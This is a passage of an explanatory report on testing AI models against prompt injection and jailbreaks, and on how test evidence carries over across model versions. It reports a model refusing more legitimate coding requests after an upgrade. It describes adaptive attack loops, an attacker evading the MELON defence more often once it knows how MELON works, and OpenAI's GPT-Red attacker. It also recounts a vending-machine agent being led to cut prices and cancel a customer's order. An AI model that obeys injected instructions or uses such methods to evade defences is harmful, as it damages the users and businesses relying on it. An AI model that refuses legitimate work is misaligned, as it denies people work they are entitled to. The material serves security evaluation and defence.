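The new scenarios and attacks are the most likely reason for the higher score. Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% in July, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, scored 6.5% in September. That is about two and a half times as high, almost the same increase as for Opus 5. Fallbacks to an older model are a less likely cause, because attacks on Fable 5 succeeded no more often when the older model answered. A separate September score on the original 28 scenarios would have settled the question.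 Without one, a reader comparing Opus 5's scores of 2.0% and 4.8% might conclude that it had become less secure over the summer, when the test had probably become harder.

### Attackers who adapt

A static test set shows whether a system resists existing attacks. An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to the target's behaviour, so it can look for weaknesses the defence has missed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. These developers had typically tested with fixed sets of attacks, or with automated attacks that had small computing budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

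The automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes several candidate texts, runs them against the defended system and scores the responses. It then selects the most promising candidates and uses the results to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best texts so far. In the reinforcement learning version, the scores also change the attacking model, so it gradually gets better at proposing attacks.

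The adaptive search succeeded far more often than the static attacks. Spotlighting marks out trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate was 2% for static attacks and 96% for the search. The team also attacked four filters that try to detect malicious text. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth.

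Attackers also succeed more often when they know how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the outside content caused them. Search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

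"Adaptive" can refer to two different advantages. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker "iterative-adaptive" if it refines its attacks by querying the target, and "defense-adaptive" if it knows how the defence works. A test report that describes an attacker as adaptive should state which of these advantages the attacker had.

Success rates also vary among adaptive attackers. He and colleagues tested a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that its developers had trained to resist injection with a method called SecOPD. Five kinds of static attack succeeded 0.52% of the time on average. One search program, which branches out from promising attacks and drops weak ones, succeeded on 15% of 40 tasks. A second, which keeps a varied pool of attacks and creates new ones from it, succeeded on 30%. Both programs had about 250 attempts per task, so the number of attempts does not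 explain why the second did better. It does partly explain why both outperformed the static attacks, which get only one try each.

Nasr and colleagues also compared automated search with people. More than 500 participants joined an online competition, and in a selected subset of scenarios and defences they collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. The result doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the search, because it combines the best efforts of many people.

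All these results describe a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. Their attacks on the filters also used the filter's confidence score, which the owner of a live system could hide. Their success rates therefore poorly predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. But they are strong evidence that an attacker who adapts can succeed almost every time against a defence that blocks nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. If the company's testers in March had only replayed a published list of attacks, the company would have learned little about such an attacker from their 1,000 failed attempts.

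### An attacker trained by self-play

Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained only to attack other models. The training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs for improving a finished base model.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, by self-play, meaning that it learned at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, such as an agent following an injected instruction. The defenders earned a reward when they resisted the attack and still completed the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing all work. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each practice scenario specified what counted as a success and what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner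 on a web page.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers in its own copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. These shares depend on how many attempts each side made, which the text of the announcement doesn't give. Still, the gap is too wide to keep assuming that the best human testers set the limit of what an attacker can do. The competition's success rates also can't be treated as an upper bound for other attackers, even those who get only a single turn.

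In another trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and rehearsed on a close simulation before it attacked the live agent. The agent then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This weakens the argument that attackers' unfamiliarity with a deployment protects it, at least where they can learn enough to build a copy. An attacker who knows nothing about the target might be much less successful.

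OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. However, this figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples. On the July version of the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, whose attacks came from people, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

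These figures are consistent because the 0.05% is for direct injections and the 20.0% is for indirect ones, and because GPT-5.5 had been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. But anyone who saw only the 0.05% would badly underestimate what competition participants could still do.

*OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI acknowledges it still needs human testers for attacks that use images and for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The summary adds that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, so other companies cannot run it against their own systems. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teams alongside the model.

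### Many successes from one technique

A strong attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks, but many of them may exploit the same weakness. In the competition, one participant submitted 63 successful attacks based on a single template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation. The attacks differed only slightly in wording and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found these near-copies by comparing the texts of the successful attacks. Training a model to ignore that template might stop all 63 attacks without fixing other weaknesses.

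Automated attackers are especially likely to repeat themselves. In reinforcement learning, an attacker usually earns the same reward for a familiar technique as for a new one, so once a technique works, the easiest way to earn more is to reuse it on the next task. Researchers have tried to prevent this by also rewarding variety, but they usually reward variety of wording, which an attacker can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

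He et al. tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks trains a better defence. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal. PISmith was clearly the stronger attacker against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. It produced 7,132 successful attacks and succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs, while RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded on 33%.

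The team then trained separate copies of the model to resist each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour. They repeated all this with another open model, Llama-8B, for which the two collections were almost the same size. Finally, they tested each copy on 40 new pairs of tasks, with three kinds of attack that were not used in its training. The table shows the highest of the three success rates.

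| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But there were only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. The fourth, for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, is eight tasks. If the two results came from independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The experiment is good evidence that more successes don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

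He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied a few techniques to many tasks. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a smaller set of recurring techniques, then had a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well the set explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.2, even as the number of successful attacks kept growing. PISmith's score stopped rising or began to fall early on.

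The team also built its own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which gets an extra reward when known techniques cannot explain a successful attack. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.6, and it collected 8,299 successful attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other attackers. Training on these attacks produced the strongest defence, with worst-case rates of 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. A large collection of attacks therefore does not weaken the defence if it covers enough techniques.

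This explanation is plausible but not established. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. The outside attacks used for the ratings were also one of the three kinds in the final test, so the two measurements are not fully independent. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled tasks, and He and colleagues do not claim that low coverage of techniques is the only cause. Their search programs used a small language model to write the attacks, so a stronger attacker might break more of the 40 tasks.

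What the company can conclude from the March test depends on how many techniques its testers used. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were 100 rewordings each of ten techniques, and that rewording made no difference to the outcome. The testers would then have only ten distinct results, one per technique, and the formula for zero successes would give an upper limit of 26% on the share of techniques that work. That limit would hold only if the ten were a random sample of all possible techniques, but in practice they are the ones the testers happened to know. If the report lists the techniques, the company can at least see which ones the testers did not try.

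### Whether incompleteness rules out a secure system

Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attack. NIST, where Vassilev works, presents the argument as a mathematical proof. It extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

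The unprovable statement in Vassilev's argument concerns the length of computer programs. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin established the basic result in the early 1970s, and its proof is short:

1. The complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of one letter have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A random text of the same length has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the text will do.
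2. Take a fixed set of rules for proving statements, and assume that the rules never prove anything false. A program can apply them mechanically and list everything they prove.
3. Suppose the rules can prove, for at least one text, that its complexity is greater than a million bits. A program could then go through the list until it reached the first proof of this kind, and print the text that the proof is about.
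4. That program has to contain only the rules, the number one million and some instructions for searching. If these take up less than a million bits, a program shorter than a million bits has printed a text that supposedly requires a longer one, which is a contradiction.
5. Above a certain level, which depends on the size of the rules, they therefore cannot prove that any text is so complex, even though almost all sufficiently long texts are.

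Applying this to security means treating the guardrails as the rules and the prompts as the texts. Because the guardrails are finite, some facts about some prompts will always be impossible to prove from the guardrails. Concluding that every set of guardrails can be evaded also requires assuming that an attacker can use such a prompt to get through.

That last step does not follow, because a guardrail that cannot prove something about a prompt can still block it. A policy that blocks every prompt is fixed and finite, and no attacker can evade it, so the claim cannot be true of all fixed policies. To take a less extreme example, no prompt, however complex, can make an assistant email the payroll to a stranger if it has no means of sending data outside the company. A prompt's complexity also doesn't determine whether it is harmful, since a random string of letters can be harmless and a short,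 simple instruction can be dangerous.

The claim becomes more plausible if the system also has to be useful. Suppose a guardrail must let through every harmless request and block every harmful one, and some requests ask the agent to run a program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, and similar results apply to most other questions about what programs do. So no guardrail can sort all such requests perfectly. But its designer can choose which mistakes it makes. A guardrail that blocks everything it cannot show to be harmless keeps attackers out but also blocks some legitimate requests. On this reading, the mathematics implies that a secure system will be less useful, perhaps much less, but not that an attacker will always succeed.

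A passed test alone cannot prove that a system is secure, because nobody can test every input. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 pieces, and the company's testers tried 1,000. The untested inputs don't necessarily include a successful attack. An engineer can know without testing that a policy of blocking everything is secure, by reading the policy. Where no such reasoning is available, as with a language model's response to an email, the company has to rely on a sample of attacks.

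According to dig.watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST recommends replacing one-time approval with continuous monitoring, testing and updating, and does not conclude that developers cannot harden AI systems. The advice is sensible, but the measurements support it better than the proof does. If the proof held for every fixed set of guardrails, it would still hold after each update. In the measurements, Nasr and colleagues fully or substantially broke all 12 of the defences they attacked, most of which had looked secure in earlier tests, and attackers have become stronger since then.

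## What happened to test results when models were replaced

By September, the company's assistant may well run on a newer model than the one its testers attacked in March. Most upgrades improved results in the developers' own repeated tests, but some did not, even though developers often present a new model as their most secure so far.

### Attacks on agents

VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that developers published in spring 2026. In Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4.8, professional red-teamers attacked browser agents in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, and with thinking on, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat describes the rate as falling with each generation, but Sonnet and Opus are separate product lines, so some of the difference may not be due to age.

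Anthropic reported in its system card that Opus 4.8, as a coding agent, resisted injection less well than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Shade's attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. VentureBeat gives no rate for Opus 4.7, so its account doesn't show how much worse Opus 4.8 did. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 resisted injection better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use.

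Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also had mixed results. It scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, but it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

In September, Anthropic ran four newer models through the same tests. The table gives the share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models had thinking on and no extra safeguards against injection.

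| Model | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) |

Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better than Fable 5, the model it replaced, in both the browser and computer-use tests. But in the browser, attacks succeeded about nine times as often against Fable 5.1 as against the older Sonnet 5. In computer use, they succeeded more often against Sonnet 5. A customer switching between product lines can't tell from the release dates which model is harder to attack.

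OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how well successive models resisted a set of known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. A higher score means that the model resisted more of the attacks. The "thinking" version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 0.2% for GPT-5.4, then rose to 3.7% for GPT-5.5.

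The card doesn't give the number of attacks in the test. A single failure gives a score of 0.998 only if the test has about 400 attacks or more, and with 400 attacks GPT-5.5 would have failed 15 times. If the attacks are independent, a rise from one failure to 15 is unlikely to be chance, though all 15 could come from one or two techniques.

In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz interprets the change as a regression and objects that 99.8% is too high for a realistic test. Both points seem right. A test that a model almost always passes can hardly show improvement, but it can still reveal a decline. By September, OpenAI had dropped the connector test because recent models scored close to the maximum. Scores that high are a good reason to stop using the test to measure progress, but a weaker reason to stop running it.

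Test results improved with the next replacements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of the company's own indirect injection attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's test but only about three in Gray Swan's.

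### Security of generated code

The widest comparison of successive versions concerns a different property, the security of the code that models write. Testers give a model an ordinary programming task and check whether an attacker could exploit the code it writes. They do not attack the model itself.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed 32 models from seven families through three successive stages. The Google and OpenAI families are proprietary. The other five (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) have open weights, meaning anyone can download the models. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the same 119 tasks in five programming languages, for a total of 380,800 programs.

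Every program faced two tests. One checked whether it did its job, and the other ran it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. If *p* of a model's 100 programs for a task pass, the chance that at least one of *k* programs drawn from the 100 passes is

1 − C(100 − p, k) / C(100, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Santos de Moura and colleagues average this chance over the tasks, first for programs that work and then for programs that both work and pass the security test. They call the difference the functionality-security gap.

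The result depends heavily on *k*, the number of tries. If five of the 100 programs for a task are secure, the chance of getting at least one secure program is 5% with one try and 97% with 50. With one try, the gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. With 50, it is the expected share of tasks for which the model produces at least one program that works but none that both works and is secure.

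Santos de Moura and colleagues found that every family's newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than its first, but none closed the gap. With one try, the gap still ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much the gap with 50 tries changed from the first stage, in percentage points. A plus sign means the gap widened.

| Family | Middle stage | Newest stage |
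|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Google | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | −0.2 (not significant) | −8.5 |
| Z.ai | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Qwen | +7.4 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Moonshot | +3.6 | no significant change |

Someone who compared only the first and last versions would miss the setbacks at Z.ai, Qwen and Moonshot. They would also miss that OpenAI's gap for one try shrank from about 0.30 to 0.10 and then grew to 0.13. These changes matter because customers use the versions in between. A developer who moved from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3 Coder in July 2025 would have waited almost seven months for Qwen 3.5, which recovered the loss.

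The evidence for the three setbacks varies in strength. Qwen 3 Coder specialises in code and doesn't reason before it answers, unlike the Qwen flagships before and after it, so the change may come from the type of model. The results for Z.ai and Moonshot are only moderately significant (p = 0.028 and 0.016). The team made 28 comparisons of this kind, so one or two would be expected to cross the 5% threshold by chance even if nothing had changed.

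The gap can also stay nearly the same when a newer model is better. Google's gap on a single try hardly changed, but the share of its flagship's programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. By the study's figures, about 44% of the working programs from Gemini 1.5 Pro were insecure, compared with 30% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who runs only code that works would therefore have run a smaller share of insecure programs with the newer model.

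Average scores can obscure cases where a newer model did worse on a particular weakness. GPT-4o's working programs never contained an out-of-bounds read, a memory error that can expose data, but some from OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never produced integer overflows, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any of the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the team examined most closely. The benchmark has only one or two tasks for some weaknesses, so these results are better evidence about those tasks than about the weaknesses in general.

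An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues used the same tasks on four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer, and that the gap was narrowing for the two proprietary families but not for Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant narrowing in all five of their open-weight families, so the lack of narrowing was probably specific to Llama rather than typical of open models. No family in either study closed the gap, and in both studies the newest proprietary models were worse than earlier versions at avoiding out-of-bounds reads.

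The tasks were public before most of the models came out, so some models may have been trained on them. This would exaggerate the improvements but can't explain the declines.

### Why versions differ

Retraining a model changes many behaviours at once, including some that its developers didn't mean to change. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at avoiding accidental destructive actions (0.90 against 0.86), but its share of safe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm was lower (0.937 against 0.977), and so was its score on connectors. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training more in some categories than in others. They don't claim to know why the models in their own study regressed.

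One weakness seems to be a side effect of the newer models' greater skill. Several tasks concern programs that an attacker can overload with a crafted input. When asked to write a program that searches a text, earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a more general version that accepts search patterns, and a hostile user can supply a pattern that takes an enormous amount of computation to match. More capable models may likewise be better both at spotting an injected instruction and at carrying it out, so a customer can't predict from capability alone whether the attack rate will rise or fall.

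Refusals also change when a model is replaced, which matters most for jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Refusals vary between settings even within one version. Without production safeguards, Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests as a coding agent, the lowest share of four recent Claude models, and 93.75% as a computer-use agent, the highest. Good results against injection are weak evidence of how a model handles jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but its twin, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

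Developers also train new models on attacks that worked against old ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Fake Chain-of-Thought, an attack named after the reasoning models write out before answering, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The same kind of training may explain why GPT-6 Astra improved much more in OpenAI's own test than in Gray Swan's.

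Some of the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt over several turns.

Replaying only the attacks that broke an old model can make its replacement look more secure even when it isn't. Suppose that each of 1,000 attacks has a 10% chance of working on the old model and, independently, the same chance on the new one. Testers collect the 100 or so attacks that broke the old model and replay them. Only about 10 break the new one, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But about 90 of the other 900 attacks, which the testers didn't replay because the old model resisted them, would now work. OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in its jailbreak tests, because attackers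 wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models.

The company therefore has reason to keep the 1,000 attacks that failed in March. A regression is an attack that used to fail and now works, so a collection of only the attacks that succeeded before would miss it.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Accidentally leaving thinking on in Gray Swan's runs also distorted comparisons between model generations, because thinking was on by default only in Anthropic's latest models. When an older model and a Claude 5 model were both labelled "without thinking", the Claude 5 model had in fact used it. For Opus 5 in computer use, thinking cut the attack success rate to about a twentieth of the rate without it, so the setting alone could have looked like a very large improvement in the model.

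With safeguards on, attacks against Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it. Readers therefore can't correct the old figures by assuming that thinking always makes attacks less successful.

The configuration tested under a model's name can also change between reports. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes a June result in which Shade succeeded in 0.41% of its coding attempts against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 figure is the rate with safeguards, so the Fable 5 figure probably is too. In September, Anthropic reported 2.42% for Fable 5 with a safeguard on tool results. By then the test included fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 had answered 99% of the requests that received a valid response. The September figure therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8, which is why it is close to that model's earlier 2.09%.

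OpenAI's models can change after release without getting a new name. The GPT-5.5 card notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The 0.998 figure for GPT-5.4 may therefore not apply to the version a customer tested on release day. Using the latest versions is fair for someone choosing a model today, but it makes the series of figures harder to use as a historical record.

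Customers sometimes get no notice of a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 while its programming interface stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests.

Chishti and colleagues also tried to detect such changes themselves. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the public web interface, ran each prompt three to five times and collected the answers by hand. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days.

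The researchers suggest that Anthropic had silently changed something, but ordinary randomness could explain the result. If each function has a 90% chance of passing, there is about a 24% chance that all five pass on one day and at least one fails on the next. The researchers also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. This small exploratory study shows how a tester might notice a change, but it is weak evidence that one occurred. A tester would need many more runs on each day to find out.

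### What to expect of the next version

Developers have published injection results for nine of the replacements discussed so far. Six made attacks less successful: GPT-5.1 to 5.2, GPT-5.2 to 5.4, GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, Opus 4.8 to 5, Sonnet 4.6 to 5, and Fable 5 to 5.1. GPT-5.5 to 5.6 made little difference on Gray Swan's benchmark. The other two, GPT-5.4 to 5.5 and Opus 4.7 to 4.8, made at least one kind of attack more successful. The developers chose which tests to run and publish, so two in nine is not a reliable estimate of how often replacing a model makes attacks more successful.

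Newer models are thus generally safer when compared across several versions, but this trend is a poor predictor of the effect of a single upgrade, and a worse one of how a single weakness will change. Different security properties can even move in opposite directions. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna had the lowest rate of successful indirect injections, at 2.94% against 3.77% for Sol, but it wrote insecure code more often than Sol.

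The company also starts from a March test in which the assistant had no failures, so when the company reruns the test on a new model, the number of failures can only stay at zero or rise. Some of the largest gains came from models that attackers had often beaten, such as GPT-5.1. A model that has just scored 0.998 has almost no room to improve but could do much worse.

Even a small risk in each scenario adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that an upgrade has a 2% chance of making each of the 50 scenarios vulnerable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one becomes vulnerable is then 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The new model might resist attacks better on average and still send out the payroll when it reads the applicant's CV.

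Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 covers refusals and how an agent handles approvals, among other behaviours. A company that relies on its assistant to ask before sending an email should test that behaviour again before switching models.

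## Carrying old evidence forward and detecting a decline

Suppose that by September the company has installed five new releases of its assistant and tested none of them. It needs to know how much of its confidence from March it can keep.

### A discount for every release

Let *C* be the probability that the old version's attack success rate is below some limit, and *f* the probability that a replacement is no worse than the version before it. If the old version is below the limit and the replacement is no worse, the replacement is below the limit too. The old version misses the limit with probability 1 − C, and the replacement is worse with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one of these happens cannot exceed the sum of the two. Confidence in the replacement is therefore at least

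C + f − 1

If the quality of the old version gives no information about whether the new one is worse, confidence is at least C × f.

The March limit was 0.3% with 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. A tester who initially considered every success rate equally likely would also put the probability of a rate below 0.3% at 95%, so the company can use 0.95 for C. With an f of 0.9, its confidence shrinks as follows:

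| Untested releases since March | Without assuming independence | With independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.33 |

These figures are lower bounds, so 0.45 means that the company can no longer justify a higher figure from the March test and its view of the releases. It does not mean there is a 55% chance that the assistant now exceeds the limit, because a release can be slightly worse than the last one and still be below 0.3%.

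The figures in the column that assumes independence are probably too high, because a better version is harder for the next one to match, and the company started from a version with no failures. The company would do better to compare September's version directly with March's. If it had good evidence for an f of 0.9 over the whole period, it would subtract 0.1 once instead of five times and keep 85%.

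The discount depends on what has changed since the test rather than on the result's age. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that no universal penalty applies for age alone, and that an old result remains evidence about the system that testers examined. Some of the testers' work also carries over in full. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow as reusable after a model update, whereas claims about the model's outputs need new evidence. The company can therefore reuse its 50 scenarios and its judge even when it can't rely on the old result.

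Counting the changes may be difficult, however. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes checking 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months. The researchers concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

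### Evidence for f

The company needs evidence to justify choosing 0.9, even if the figure sounds cautious. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the method should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, the company would need to see eight replacements in a row that were no worse before it could use an f of 0.9.

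When only *s* of the *n* cases were successes, the rule becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Of the nine model replacements with published injection results, seven were no worse, counting the one that made little difference, so *f* is 8/11, or about 0.73. After one untested release, the company is left with at least 68%. After five, that lower bound falls to zero, or to 19% if the company assumes independence. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this rule probably optimistic, because the next product may differ from its predecessors in some important way.

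Engineers often argue informally that a new system is at least as good as the old one. But Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, know of no case where anyone has assigned a probability to that belief. For a repair to a known bug, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers who try to improve a program succeed more often than not. Retraining a model is a much less targeted change, so even 0.5 may not be cautious for it.

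The argument for carrying old evidence forward is stronger when engineers leave the old system alone and add an independent check that can only stop actions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that the new system can then fail only where the old one failed, but still allows some doubt because additions occasionally introduce faults. A safeguard that passes blocked requests to an older model does not qualify, because the older model may obey an injection that the newer one would have ignored.

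### Results from reliability engineering

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have faced the company's problem for decades, usually with much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. After a run without failures, an assessor who began with no knowledge of the failure rate can expect only an even chance of another equally long one, as with the company's 1,000 attempts. Testers would therefore need a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to show that the program has an even chance of running for another billion.

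A history of small improvements doesn't close this gap. Reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to a part too weak to take it. Repairs to some large programs eventually reach a point where the next one is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The harm a bad repair can do also has no upper limit, so Littlewood and Strigini see no way to trust a repaired program except to run it for a long time.

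Littlewood and colleagues later worked out what an assessor can claim by combining old evidence with some new testing. In their model, an old system and its replacement each have a fixed but unknown probability of failing on a random demand. The assessor states only C and f, and then the replacement passes *n* tests. The model assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, and that both systems operate in the same environment.

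Many sets of beliefs are compatible with the same C and f, and the method uses the one that gives the replacement the highest expected failure rate. In this worst case, the probability that the old system meets the limit and the replacement is no worse is exactly C + f − 1, in which case both systems only just meet the limit. All the remaining probability goes to a single failure rate, one that is above the limit but not so high that the replacement would almost certainly have failed its tests.

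The table applies their formula to the company, with C at 0.95, f at 0.9 and one new release. For comparison, the last column leaves out March and starts with every failure rate equally likely.

| Clean attempts on the new release | Expected success rate, worst case with March evidence | Expected success rate without March evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.88% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 0.98% |
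| 1,000 | 0.31% | 0.10% |

Ten clean attempts bring the worst case from 15% to below 1%, because they nearly rule out a release that fails most of the time. Further clean testing cannot bring it below 0.3%, because the old version may have been exactly at its limit and the new one no better. After about 300 clean attempts, the new results alone would give a lower figure, but that figure depends on the company's starting assumption and is not a worst case. Old evidence is therefore most useful when the company can run only a small retest.

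An assessor can remove the 0.3% floor by showing that the old system may have been far better than its limit, or even free of faults. Engineers can sometimes argue this for simple software that shuts down a reactor, but they can hardly argue it for a language model that reads email.

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to take everything known about the old system as the starting belief about the new one and then update it with new tests, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 0.0026%, but this method gives 0.0009%. If the old system was terrible, its replacement may have improved just enough to pass the tests and still be bad.

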